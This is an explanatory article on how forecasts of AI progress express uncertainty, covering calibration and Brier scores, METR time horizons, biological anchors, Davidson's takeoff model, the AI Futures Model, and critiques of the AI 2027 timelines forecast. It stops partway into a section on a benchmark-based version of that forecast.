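# Communicating Uncertainty and Sensitivity in Forecasts of AI Progress and Its Economic Effects

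## Forecasts, ranges and calibration

Forecasts of AI progress estimate when AI systems will reach a given level of ability, or how much those systems will change output, employment and wages. Some come from surveys of AI researchers, and some from platforms such as Metaculus, which pool many people's predictions. Others extend a measured trend or use simulation models of how computing power and research effort lead to better AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that forecast dates from surveys, prediction markets and computing-based models have all moved earlier over the past five years. It also reports that few of the field's forecasts have come due, so there is little evidence for judging forecasters' accuracy. Language models largely drafted the review, and its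 authors checked it.

Many forecasters now publish their assumptions and code with their forecasts, along with tables showing how the results change when an assumption changes. People who study these forecasts disagree about whether this practice makes the forecasts more accurate and useful or only makes guesses look exact.

### The forms a forecast takes

A forecast that gives only a date is ambiguous, because the date might be the most likely year, the year by which the forecaster gives even odds, or an average. A probability attached to a deadline is clearer. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, puts the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 at 35–65%. It also expects AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive at some point in 2027, provided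 that nobody deliberately slows development by much. This second forecast is conditional, so a large deliberate slowdown would void it rather than prove it wrong.

Percentiles give more information than a single estimate. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisited her January forecast of the length of software task the best AI would manage by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. Her median was 24 hours, her 20th percentile about 15 hours and her 80th about 40, so she put a 60% probability on a value between about 15 and 40 hours. Simulation models give a full distribution, with a probability for every year.

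A scenario describes one way events could unfold, and its dates are easy to misread. In AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, a "superhuman coder" arrives in 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the model that accompanied the story, defines this as an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. In their simulations, 2027 was among the most likely arrival years, but once they allowed for factors outside the models, Lifland's median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028.

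The most likely year for a milestone (the mode) is earlier than the even-odds year (the median) because the milestone cannot arrive before today but could be delayed by decades. The probability is concentrated early, with a long late tail. Lifland's first simulation based on the trend in AI task length had a modal year of 2026, a median of August 2027 and an 80% range from October 2025 to 2039.

The mean is later still. Lifland and Jurkovic allowed for a delay while a capable AI is made fast and cheap enough to count, with an 80% range from half a month to 30 months. They gave this delay a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The same belief therefore gives a most likely delay of about nine days, a median of just under four months and a mean of about fourteen months. The mean is also a poor summary for dates because any chance that the milestone never arrives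 makes it infinite, while the median stays finite as long as that chance is below half.

### Calibration, sharpness and the Brier score

Forecasters are calibrated when their stated probabilities match what happens. Events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and their 80% ranges contain the truth about 80% of the time. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that rain forecasts meet this standard. Philip Tetlock collected probabilities from foreign-policy experts for many years and found that the experts were generally overconfident. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, compares the two records to argue that readers need to know which sort of expert is speaking.

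Suppose a forecaster gives 80% ranges for the year-end scores on ten AI benchmarks, and six of the ranges contain the result, when about eight should. The forecaster looks overconfident, with ranges that are too narrow, but the evidence is weak because a calibrated forecaster would get six or fewer out of ten about 12% of the time. Sixty out of a hundred would be strong evidence of overconfidence. But these calculations assume that each range hits or misses independently of the others, which is seldom true of forecasts about AI. If progress is faster than the forecaster expected, most of that year's ranges will miss on the same side, and a single mistake may explain all four misses.

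A forecast can be well calibrated without being useful. Where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Such a forecast lacks sharpness, which for a range means narrowness. Lifland's May 2025 revision of the second simulation in *Timelines Forecast* gave an 80% range for the superhuman coder of February 2026 to 2095. A range that wide may fairly reflect the uncertainty, but it gives a planner little to act on.

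The Brier score rewards both qualities. For a yes-or-no question it is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which equals 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

A lower Brier score is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. A forecaster who believes the probability is *q* but states *p* can expect an average score of *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². Only the last term depends on the stated forecast, and it is zero when *p* = *q*, so stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. For example, a forecaster who believes the probability is 70% can expect a score of 0.21 by stating 70% and 0.25 by stating 90%. A formula with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

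Murphy showed in 1973 that the average score over many forecasts splits into three parts. The first is calibration, the squared difference between stated confidence and the share of forecasts that came true at that level. The second is resolution, which measures how much those shares differ between confidence levels, so a forecaster who always says "30%" has none. The third depends on how hard the questions were.

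A single event cannot show that a forecaster is miscalibrated. As Issues in Science and Technology explains, one outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's model, even under the group's most aggressive settings, gave a probability below 4% that AI would speed up AI progress at least 1.7-fold by November. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, then published an estimate of the pace at the AI company Anthropic, which Lifland and colleagues read as implying that this had happened. When an event forecast at 4% happens, the Brier score is 0.92, close to the worst possible score of 1. But about one in 25 events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 4% does happen, and a simulation that produces hundreds of numbers will contain several such misses for anyone who looks for them afterwards. The outcome is also only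 an estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times.

The event is still evidence about which forecast to trust, though that is a separate question from calibration. If a rival forecaster had given it 40%, the odds between the rival's view and the model should move tenfold in the rival's favour.

### METR's time horizon

Many recent forecasts rest on one measurement, METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human time, that it completes half the time. They found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

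METR gets the figure by fitting an S-shaped (logistic) curve to each model's results, with the chance of success falling as tasks lengthen:

chance of success on a task of length *t* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve reaches 80%. Working from METR's results, Lifland and Jurkovic take it to be about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

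A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the AI works; on tasks they complete, AI agents are usually several times faster than people. It also doesn't mean that the AI can do whatever a person can do in two hours, because the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the people on whom the timings are based to new hires, who know little of a project's background. Nor does succeeding "half the time" mean that the AI has an even chance on every task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

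*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR warned in May 2026 that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

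### One extrapolation, worked through

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady pace, the wait until it reaches a chosen threshold is simple arithmetic:

time to threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current horizon)

The logarithm is the number of doublings remaining. Lifland and Jurkovic started in March 2025 from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, the figure for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and used a central doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland's central guess was that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten work-years, or 20,000 hours at 2,000 working hours a year. That is 80,000 times the starting horizon, so reaching it takes 16.3 doublings, or about 73 months. The table shows the result of changing one input at a time.

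| Input changed | Doubling time | Threshold | Doublings | Wait from March 2025 | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 months | 10 work-years | 16.3 | 73 months | Spring 2031 |
| Doubling time | 7 months | 10 work-years | 16.3 | 114 months | Autumn 2034 |
| Threshold | 4.5 months | 1.5 work-months | 10.0 | 45 months | End of 2028 |

This is a one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis. Both substitute values are plausible, since seven months is the long-run doubling time that Kwa and colleagues measured, and 1.5 work-months is the threshold that Jurkovic chose for the same forecast. The forecast date is more sensitive to the doubling time than to the threshold. Cutting the threshold eighty-fold brings the date forward by only 28 months, because the date depends on the threshold's logarithm. Lengthening the doubling time by a little more than half pushes the date back by 41 months, because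 every doubling then takes longer.

### Parameters, structure and definitions

The table covers parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the value of a number inside a model. Lifland and Jurkovic's 80% range for the doubling time was 2.5 to 9 months. With the ten-year threshold, the wait is 41 months at the low end of that range and 147 months at the high end.

The model may also have the wrong form, which is called structural uncertainty. With the ten-year threshold, Lifland's published simulation had a median of August 2027, nearly four years before the plain formula's date of spring 2031. Most of the difference arises because the simulation allows some chance that the horizon grows faster than exponentially and includes a feedback in which AI speeds up AI research. The plain formula cannot represent either feature, whatever doubling time is used. After a forecast misses, it can be hard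 to tell whether the model's settings or its structure were at fault. When METR's estimate of the speed-up surprised them in 2026, Lifland and colleagues examined both possibilities and could not reach a strong conclusion.

Definitional uncertainty is doubt about what is being forecast. Sarma and colleagues discuss a survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Part of the 69-year gap reflects a belief that adoption will lag behind ability, but a reader who calls both milestones "human-level AI" will see a contradiction or, worse, average the two dates.

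The value of a parameter can also depend on a definition. Lifland's ten work-years applied to tasks like METR's, timed in METR's way. The corresponding guess for real work, timed on the best people with strong incentives, was six months. Putting six months into the formula would shorten the wait from 73 months to 54, but that answer would be wrong because the 4.5-month doubling time comes from METR's tasks. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear what horizon corresponds to an "automated coder" (an AI that a leading company would sooner keep than its human software engineers), and that perhaps no finite horizon does.

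### Two questions about publishing assumptions

Publishing the inputs to a forecast might improve the forecast, since people who have to write down a threshold may notice that they have no support for it. Testing this would require comparing the scores of forecasters who state their assumptions with the scores of those who do not, over enough resolved questions to measure calibration.

Publishing might also help readers understand how uncertain a forecast is and which assumptions it depends on. Testing this requires experiments on readers, and the results need not match the findings on accuracy. Writing out a guess may not make it more accurate but may still show readers that it is a guess. A careful table may sharpen the forecaster's thinking even if readers remember only one year from it.

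Issues in Science and Technology recounts that in 1951 American intelligence analysts agreed to describe an attack on Yugoslavia as "a serious possibility". When one of them, Sherman Kent, asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from one in five to four in five. Figures would have exposed the disagreement at once. Some experts are reluctant to give figures because they feel a number conveys more precision than they have. The article argues that decisionmakers who get no figure will supply their own, and may then act with too much or too little confidence.

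## The case for publishing the model and its assumptions

Every forecast of AI progress rests on assumptions, whether or not the forecaster writes them down. Forecasters who publish quantified models argue that written assumptions are more useful because other people can check and change them. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that a model lets the project's members weigh many trends and arguments openly instead of in their heads. It admits that data support only some of the model's inputs and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

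If advocates of publishing models and their assumptions are right, critics should find errors in published models. People who disagree about a date should be able to name the assumption behind their disagreement, and readers should be able to see why a forecaster changed a date.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra set the pattern in 2020 with a long report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. She forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. To do this, she estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI system to do what a human brain does, and when a developer could afford it. Earlier forecasters, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec, had estimated when computers would perform as many operations per second as a brain.

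Her calculation has four main inputs. The most important is the amount of computation that training would require with the methods of 2020. She estimated it from biological reference points, or "anchors", such as the computation a brain performs between birth and adulthood. She also needed the pace at which better algorithms cut that requirement, the price of computing, and the sum a developer would spend on one training run. Spending, price and algorithms combine into a single quantity:

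affordable effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, so a method that reaches the same performance with half the operations doubles effective compute. The chance that transformative AI is possible by a given year is then the chance that it requires no more effective compute than a developer could afford that year.

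The requirement is very uncertain, because estimates of the brain's computation differ by several factors of ten. If affordable effective compute grew tenfold every three years, a requirement a thousand times larger would delay the date by nine years, and by longer once spending could no longer grow quickly. Sarma and colleagues report that modest changes in the biological estimates can move the result by decades. Cotra published a conservative and an aggressive version along with her best guess, and *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* sets them side by side:

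| | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| Chance by 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Median year | 2090 | 2050 | 2040 |

The same method produces all three columns, and the aggressive probability for 2036 is more than twenty times the conservative one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expected AI sooner, rejected the report's method itself, as Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* recounts. Holden Karnofsky, then chief executive of the foundation that Cotra wrote for, replied in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021) that he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful. In his view, the report estimates when developers could afford to train such a system by enormous amounts of trial and error, judging from present machine learning, rather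 than the most likely year. The real date could be much later if some crucial tasks lack training data or cannot be learned by trial and error. It could also be much earlier if someone designs better algorithms, perhaps with help from neuroscience. Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* adds that Cotra presents the report in the same way.

Under this defence, almost no outcome would refute the forecast, because the date can be wrong in either direction for reasons outside the model. And a reader who remembers only "2050" has kept the figure that Karnofsky warned against taking literally. But publishing the inputs did let people later judge the assumptions separately from the date. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander concludes that events have mostly borne out the assumptions that Cotra's contemporaries disputed, while her headline date no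 longer looks plausible. Alexander co-wrote AI 2027, so he is not neutral.

### Davidson's takeoff model

Cotra's calculation leaves out the possibility that AI might help with AI research. Tom Davidson added it in 2023, also for Open Philanthropy, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*. He asks whether human-level AI would arrive suddenly or nearly as capable AI would exist many years earlier. His model divides research on AI software and hardware into many tasks. As effective compute grows, AI can do more of the tasks, which speeds up research and raises effective compute further. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives his main result as about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them.

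The research group Epoch AI wrote the code. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the accompanying website, where readers can enter their own inputs and see the results change.

Davidson's sensitivity analysis ranks the inputs by influence. One reviewer of the report judged that the most important input was probably the "FLOP gap", the ratio between the effective compute needed to train an AI that can do every cognitive task and the amount needed for one that can do the easiest 20%. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation.

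Suppose full automation requires 10,000 times as much effective compute as the 20% mark, and effective compute grows tenfold a year without any help from AI. Crossing that gap takes at most four years, and less once AI speeds up the research. If the ratio is only 100, it takes at most two. But if the requirement for full automation stays the same, a smaller gap also means that AI reaches the 20% mark later and has less time to speed up research. Full automation then arrives later, after a more sudden transition, which few people would work out without the model.

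### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Model, published in December 2025, continues this line of work. It uses measurements of AI performance instead of comparisons with the brain and focuses on the software side of AI research at a leading company.

The calculation begins with coding. The authors take METR's time-horizon trend and guess the horizon that an automated coder would need, much as in the extrapolation above. They then make the horizon depend on effective compute instead of calendar time, so it grows more slowly if investment or chip supply slows. They also allow each doubling of the horizon to be easier than the last, because they expect AI to eventually beat people at tasks of any length.

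Even when coding is fast, the computing power needed for experiments still limits research. The model therefore tracks a separate skill, "research taste", which means choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. In the model, AI reaches the "superhuman AI researcher" stage when it matches the best human researcher at this skill, and the company then no longer needs human researchers.

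Better coding and better taste both add to research effort, which makes AI software more efficient, though with diminishing returns because new ideas become harder to find. More efficient software increases effective compute, which improves coding and taste again.

A ratio, *b*, measures the strength of this loop. Once AI does all the research and only its taste improves, each doubling of its contribution to research speed takes *b* times as long as the one before. Ten doublings then take (1 − *b*¹⁰)/(1 − *b*) times as long as the first. With *b* = 0.7, roughly the value in the model behind AI 2027, that is 3.2 times as long. With *b* = 1.2, the median in the newer model, it is 26 times. In 38% of the newer model's simulations, *b* is below 1, so each doubling takes less time than the last. This comparison leaves out growth in computing power, which makes the full model's takeoffs faster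 than *b* alone suggests.

The simulations use Monte Carlo sampling. In each run, the program draws a value for every uncertain input from a range set by a forecaster, then calculates one possible history. The model's probability that the automated coder arrives by 2030 is the share of runs in which it does. The program links some of the draws, so that runs with fast progress in coding also tend to have fast progress in taste. As a result, early arrival and rapid takeoff tend to occur in the same runs. A *b* as low as the AI 2027 value occurs in 17% of all runs, but in 35% of the runs in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027.

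The project's website has five main sliders for the most influential inputs, and further options that switch parts of the model off. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, tried replacing the accelerating horizon trend with a steady exponential one. With his other inputs unchanged, the automated coder arrived five years later, in 2034. A steady trend with the faster doubling time of recent models, about four months, gave 2030. He then doubted that he should have left the other inputs unchanged, because the horizon an automated coder needs may depend on how one reads the trend.

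### The forecasters' own adjustments

The authors' own forecasts differ from the model's output. With Eli Lifland's inputs, the December model gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder. Lifland's own median was mid-2032, and he moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. He expected the model to contain mistakes he had not found, and he thought a shortage of training data might slow progress in ways the model left out. For the period after the automated coder, he adjusted toward faster progress. The model gave a 43% chance that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, would follow within three years. He raised this to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

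Kokotajlo felt that the automated coder was no more than five years away, but he mostly deferred to the model, keeping its median and widening the range at both ends. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, found the model's 70% chance by January 2030 too confident and lowered it to 60%.

A reader who runs the code will not get the authors' actual forecasts. The difference comes from their judgement, which the model was supposed to make explicit. But they state the size of each adjustment and the main reasons for it, so a critic who thinks Lifland's extra eighteen months is too much can say so without disputing the equations.

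### Why the August 2026 update added two anchors

The forecast date for the automated coder depends heavily on how much effective compute the model assumes it requires. In December the authors set that level from time horizons alone, but they later doubted that any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. Lifland and colleagues also attribute the August change to strong disagreement about whether horizons grow faster than exponentially, a question whose answer can change the forecast enormously.

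Their preferred alternative is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1, the part that AI contributes:

time to automated coder = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median inputs are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026 gives the date in the first row of this table, which matches the authors' calculator. Each of the other rows changes one input.

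| Input changed | Uplift today | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Wait | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Uplift needed | 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| Doubling time | 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift today | 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 months | Spring 2030 |

The substitute values all appear in the update. The full model's median uplift at the automated coder is 32. The update infers a doubling time of 3.5 months from staff surveys at Anthropic, and 1.04 is roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound for the present. The main attraction of the new anchor is that its dates are less sensitive to the choice of threshold. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32 adds less than four months, whereas the two time-horizon thresholds compared above give dates more than two years apart.

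However, the result now depends more on today's uplift, which is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an uplift of about 4 in an April 2026 survey. Such self-reports deserve caution. Sarma and colleagues describe an earlier METR trial in which experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them 20% faster when the tools had slowed them by 19%.

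The other new anchor is revenue. The forecasters relate the leading AI company's annual revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and guess what that company will earn when it reaches the automated coder milestone. Revenue is easier to observe than uplift but less directly related to coding ability. It also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to customers. Each forecaster weights the three anchors, giving uplift the most weight, and the model combines them.

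Lifland and colleagues find it somewhat encouraging that all three anchors produced similar dates, but this agreement is weak evidence because the anchors feed the same simulation and the same people chose the inputs. They concede that they may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results first, but Lifland saw the simple uplift model's output before he set his uplift inputs.

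### Finding errors

Critics have found errors in these models. After AI 2027 appeared, a pseudonymous blogger, titotal, examined its timelines model in detail. Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted several of the criticisms and offered titotal $500 under a scheme that rewards people who find mistakes. Trent Kannegieter wrote a long outside review of Davidson's model, giving five arguments for later dates, and published it with Davidson's encouragement.

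Lifland's fullest defence of publishing an imperfect model is in his reply to titotal. One reason he gives is "reasoning transparency", meaning that readers should see where an estimate comes from even when the modelling has serious flaws, which also allows people like titotal to criticise it. He also argues that a "least bad" model is worth publishing because others can build on it or beat it. He responds to the complaint that data support few of the inputs by saying that nobody can yet validate every part of a model that includes all the important factors. The alternative is to leave some factors out, and leaving out AI's effect on AI research amounts to setting that effect at zero.

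The argument about omitted factors is strong because a plain trend line also contains guesses, and they are harder to see. The "least bad" argument is weaker. It compares a model with its rivals, but Sarma and colleagues find that few independent models exist, and even the best available model can be too unreliable to influence a decision much.

### Locating disagreements

In August 2026 Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland used the same model with different inputs and weights. All three put the 10th percentile for the automated coder in the first half of 2027. Their medians were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030, and their 90th percentiles were April 2030, January 2050 and October 2070. Comparing only the medians would hide that the three nearly agree on how soon the automated coder could arrive and differ most on how long it might take if progress is slow.

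Publishing a model helps less when people disagree about its method. Yudkowsky objected to using the brain as a guide at all, and Cotra's model has no input that can be changed to reflect that objection. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2022 review in which Jennifer Lin argued that the calculation may do little to change the views of people who start with different beliefs about the key quantities. A published model can show people where they disagree without giving them a reason to change their minds.

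### Tracing updates

The AI Futures Project's account of its change of view in 2025 is the best evidence for traceability. With Lifland's median inputs, the older model put the superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new one in December 2031. The authors divided the five years by cause:

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates of inputs, mostly for the growth of time horizons | About 1 year |
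| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder arrives | About 2 years |
| Slower expected growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments added as a separate input | About 1 year |

They also state that improvements to the modelling changed their views more than new evidence about AI did. A reader who saw only the two dates might have concluded that AI progress had slowed sharply. The rows are approximate, and in a model with feedback, the share attributed to each change can depend on the order in which one makes them.

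People outside the original team can also update a model whose inputs are public. With Davidson's own settings, his model forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and the AI Futures Project reports that the same model with newer data gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Published code does not by itself make clear what a forecast means, though. Until August 2026 the AI Futures Project had not made clear whether its dates allowed for a deliberate slowdown, such as government intervention. Its supplementary material implied that they did, but some of its forecasters assumed they did not. The dates now assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible. Comparisons with the earlier dates have to allow for this change.

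### Independent testing

Sarma and colleagues accept much of this case but argue that publication alone is not enough. They find that no one has systematically replicated or stress-tested either Cotra's or Davidson's model. Small teams build the influential models, and outsiders seldom try to reproduce the results, look for coding errors or test different assumptions. Climate modelling, by contrast, has had large expert communities for decades.

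They recommend that independent researchers repeat the main forecasts and publish sensitivity analyses of the key inputs. They want review teams to look for conditions in which a model's predictions fail, and other groups to build models with different structures, in case the existing ones share a flaw. They also propose a common record of the assumptions in each leading model, so that readers can see why models disagree. Researchers should compare the predictions with outcomes as they arrive. Universities, governments and civil society groups would share the work, and forecasting bodies would be independent of the companies whose futures they predict.

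The AI Futures Model meets part of this standard. Its developers publish a sensitivity analysis and invite criticism, but the people who choose the inputs also built the model. The three August forecasts all come from within the project, so their spread probably understates the disagreement in a wider group. Sarma and colleagues concede that if the shortest forecasts are right, most of their programme will come too late. They reply that building the machinery unnecessarily would do far less harm than going without it.

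### Readers who ignore the sliders

Many readers will see a date in a headline and never open the website. For them, publishing the assumptions only lends the date some authority. Even interested readers can struggle with the assumptions. One commenter on the AI Futures Model found the number of inputs overwhelming and felt obliged to trust whoever had estimated them. The project pointed to its sensitivity analysis and five main sliders, which reduce the effort required of the reader but don't eliminate it.

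Defenders can answer that a few careful readers are enough to find errors, and everyone benefits from the corrections. One blogger's work on the AI 2027 model led its authors to promise changes. But publishing is also meant to show ordinary readers how uncertain a forecast is, and for that purpose the default display matters more than the controls.

Lifland agreed that the 2025 timelines forecast did not say prominently that it depended on debatable inputs as well as measured trends. He hesitated to add a warning because he feared that readers unused to such forecasts would dismiss the forecast as useless, though he admitted that this might be motivated reasoning. In his defence, he noted that the first graph on the page showed forecasts from three sources. One was FutureSearch, an outside forecasting company, whose model gave a median of 2032, while the other two gave 2027 and 2028. The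 August 2026 update also opens with a chart of all three authors' distributions, which readers see before any controls.

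## The case that published models add false precision

In mid-2025, the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, went through the code behind the AI 2027 timelines forecast. titotal objected that the AI Futures Project had attached simulations, graphs and five research supplements to a gripping story, so that readers would think its dates were extrapolated from data when they rested mostly on guesses. titotal did not object to people building rough models as an exercise.

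This is an unusual kind of false precision, because the ranges that Lifland and Jurkovic published were wide. titotal objected that the method behind those ranges looked more rigorous than it was.

### A curve that reaches infinity

The simpler of the forecast's two versions extrapolates the growth of METR's time horizon until it reaches the length a superhuman coder would need. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the horizon would keep doubling at a steady pace, 45% that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, and 10% that each would take 10% more. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%.

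Most of titotal's critique concerns the case in which the doublings get shorter. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05 and the one after that about 3.6. Write *T*₀ for the first doubling time and α for the fraction by which each doubling shortens. The total is then the sum of a geometric series:

time for *n* doublings = (*T*₀/α) × (1 − (1 − α)^*n*)

As *n* grows, the term (1 − α)^*n* shrinks towards zero and the total time approaches *T*₀/α. With *T*₀ = 4.5 months and α = 0.1, that limit is 45 months, so a curve that starts in March 2025 goes through infinitely many doublings and reaches an infinite horizon around the end of 2028. After that date the formula gives meaningless results, such as the complex number titotal got for the horizon in 2030.

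The worked example above needed 16.3 doublings to get from 15 minutes to ten work-years. This table varies only α:

| α | Wait from March 2025 | Arrival | Horizon becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73 months | Spring 2031 | Never |
| 5% | 51 months | Mid-2029 | Autumn 2032 |
| 10% | 37 months | Spring 2028 | End of 2028 |
| 15% | 28 months | Summer 2027 | Autumn 2027 |

The date at which the time horizon becomes infinite does not depend on the starting horizon. A Reddit user changed the starting point in the published simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely arrival was still in 2026. The change adds about 36 doublings, which would take more than thirteen years at a steady doubling time, but with α = 0.1 the wait grows only from 37 months to just under 45.

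The threshold also loses most of its influence. Lowering it from Lifland's ten work-years to Jurkovic's 1.5 work-months brings the forecast date forward by 28 months with steady doubling, but by only about eight when α is 0.1. So the two forecasters could disagree eighty-fold about what a superhuman coder requires and still get similar dates, because they chose the same curve.

In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answers that the nanosecond test takes the model outside its intended use. The forecasters chose their probabilities for a world in which AI could already do 15-minute tasks, and nobody would give doubling times the same chance of shortening if AI could only do nanosecond tasks. Lifland made the same point in his notes to the May 2025 revision. The reply is fair, but the original code didn't make that adjustment, so someone has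 to make it by hand.

### The constant without a range

The program drew most inputs from a range, but it used exactly 10% for α in every run with shortening doublings. titotal thought this extraordinary for one of the most influential numbers in the model. Lifland has since agreed that the choice was crude. In *50*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), he said that a factor of 0.9 had seemed "roughly reasonable" and that he had put no uncertainty on it.

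When Lifland gave α a range in May 2025, the median moved by only about a month in each version. This doesn't rebut the criticism or show that 10% was the right centre. One would expect a small shift if the new range was centred near the old value, since faster and slower draws largely cancel. Peter Johnson, an outside critic, suggested or inspired all the other changes in that revision, which mattered more. The largest corrected how the model let AI speed up research, and delayed the median by 13 months in the simpler version and 8 in the other.

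titotal had found a symptom of that problem by running the speed-up equation backwards. It implied that progress in algorithms was already 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate of the gain from AI tools was 3–30%. thezvi accepts the calculation. In the interview with Filan, Lifland described the underlying error. The model treated AI that doubles the speed of research as doubling the rate of progress, and so ignored the fact that each further improvement is harder to find. The later model from the AI Futures Project corrects this, which is one reason its dates are later.

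### Should the doublings get shorter at all?

Lifland argues that doubling times should shorten because an AI better than people at every task would succeed at tasks of any length. Its time horizon would be infinite, which a steady exponential never reaches. He also thinks that going from one-minute to five-minute tasks means learning many unrelated skills, while going from hundred-year to five-hundred-year projects takes few new ones, because planning and noticing mistakes carry over.

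titotal doubts that this holds for language models, which learn from examples, since examples of long projects are much scarcer than examples of short ones. titotal also worked out what the curve implies late on. With α = 0.1, the horizon goes from a thousand work-years to ten thousand in about five weeks. Neither computing power nor staff would change much in five weeks, and the model accounts for AI's help with research separately, so it is unclear what would cause the jump. thezvi's answer is that an AI that can recover from its own errors over a year of work has already solved most of what makes ten years hard.

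Some later evidence supports Lifland, but only for some tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that AI can keep finding and fixing its mistakes on software tasks whose results are easy to check, and that successive doublings on these tasks are already getting easier. It adds that poor judgement still holds AI back on many other tasks. This supports shortening doubling times for checkable work, but it doesn't supply a value for α, and a company's engineers do much work that can't be checked automatically. Lifland told Filan that if he were right, he would expect the curve relating success to task length in METR's data to flatten, but that this may not have begun.

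### The benchmark curve that fed nothing

Lifland put more weight on the other version, which starts from RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored AI research tasks. It estimates when AI will score 1.5, roughly what the best human could achieve, and then adds the time needed to cross a series of gaps between the benchmark and real work.

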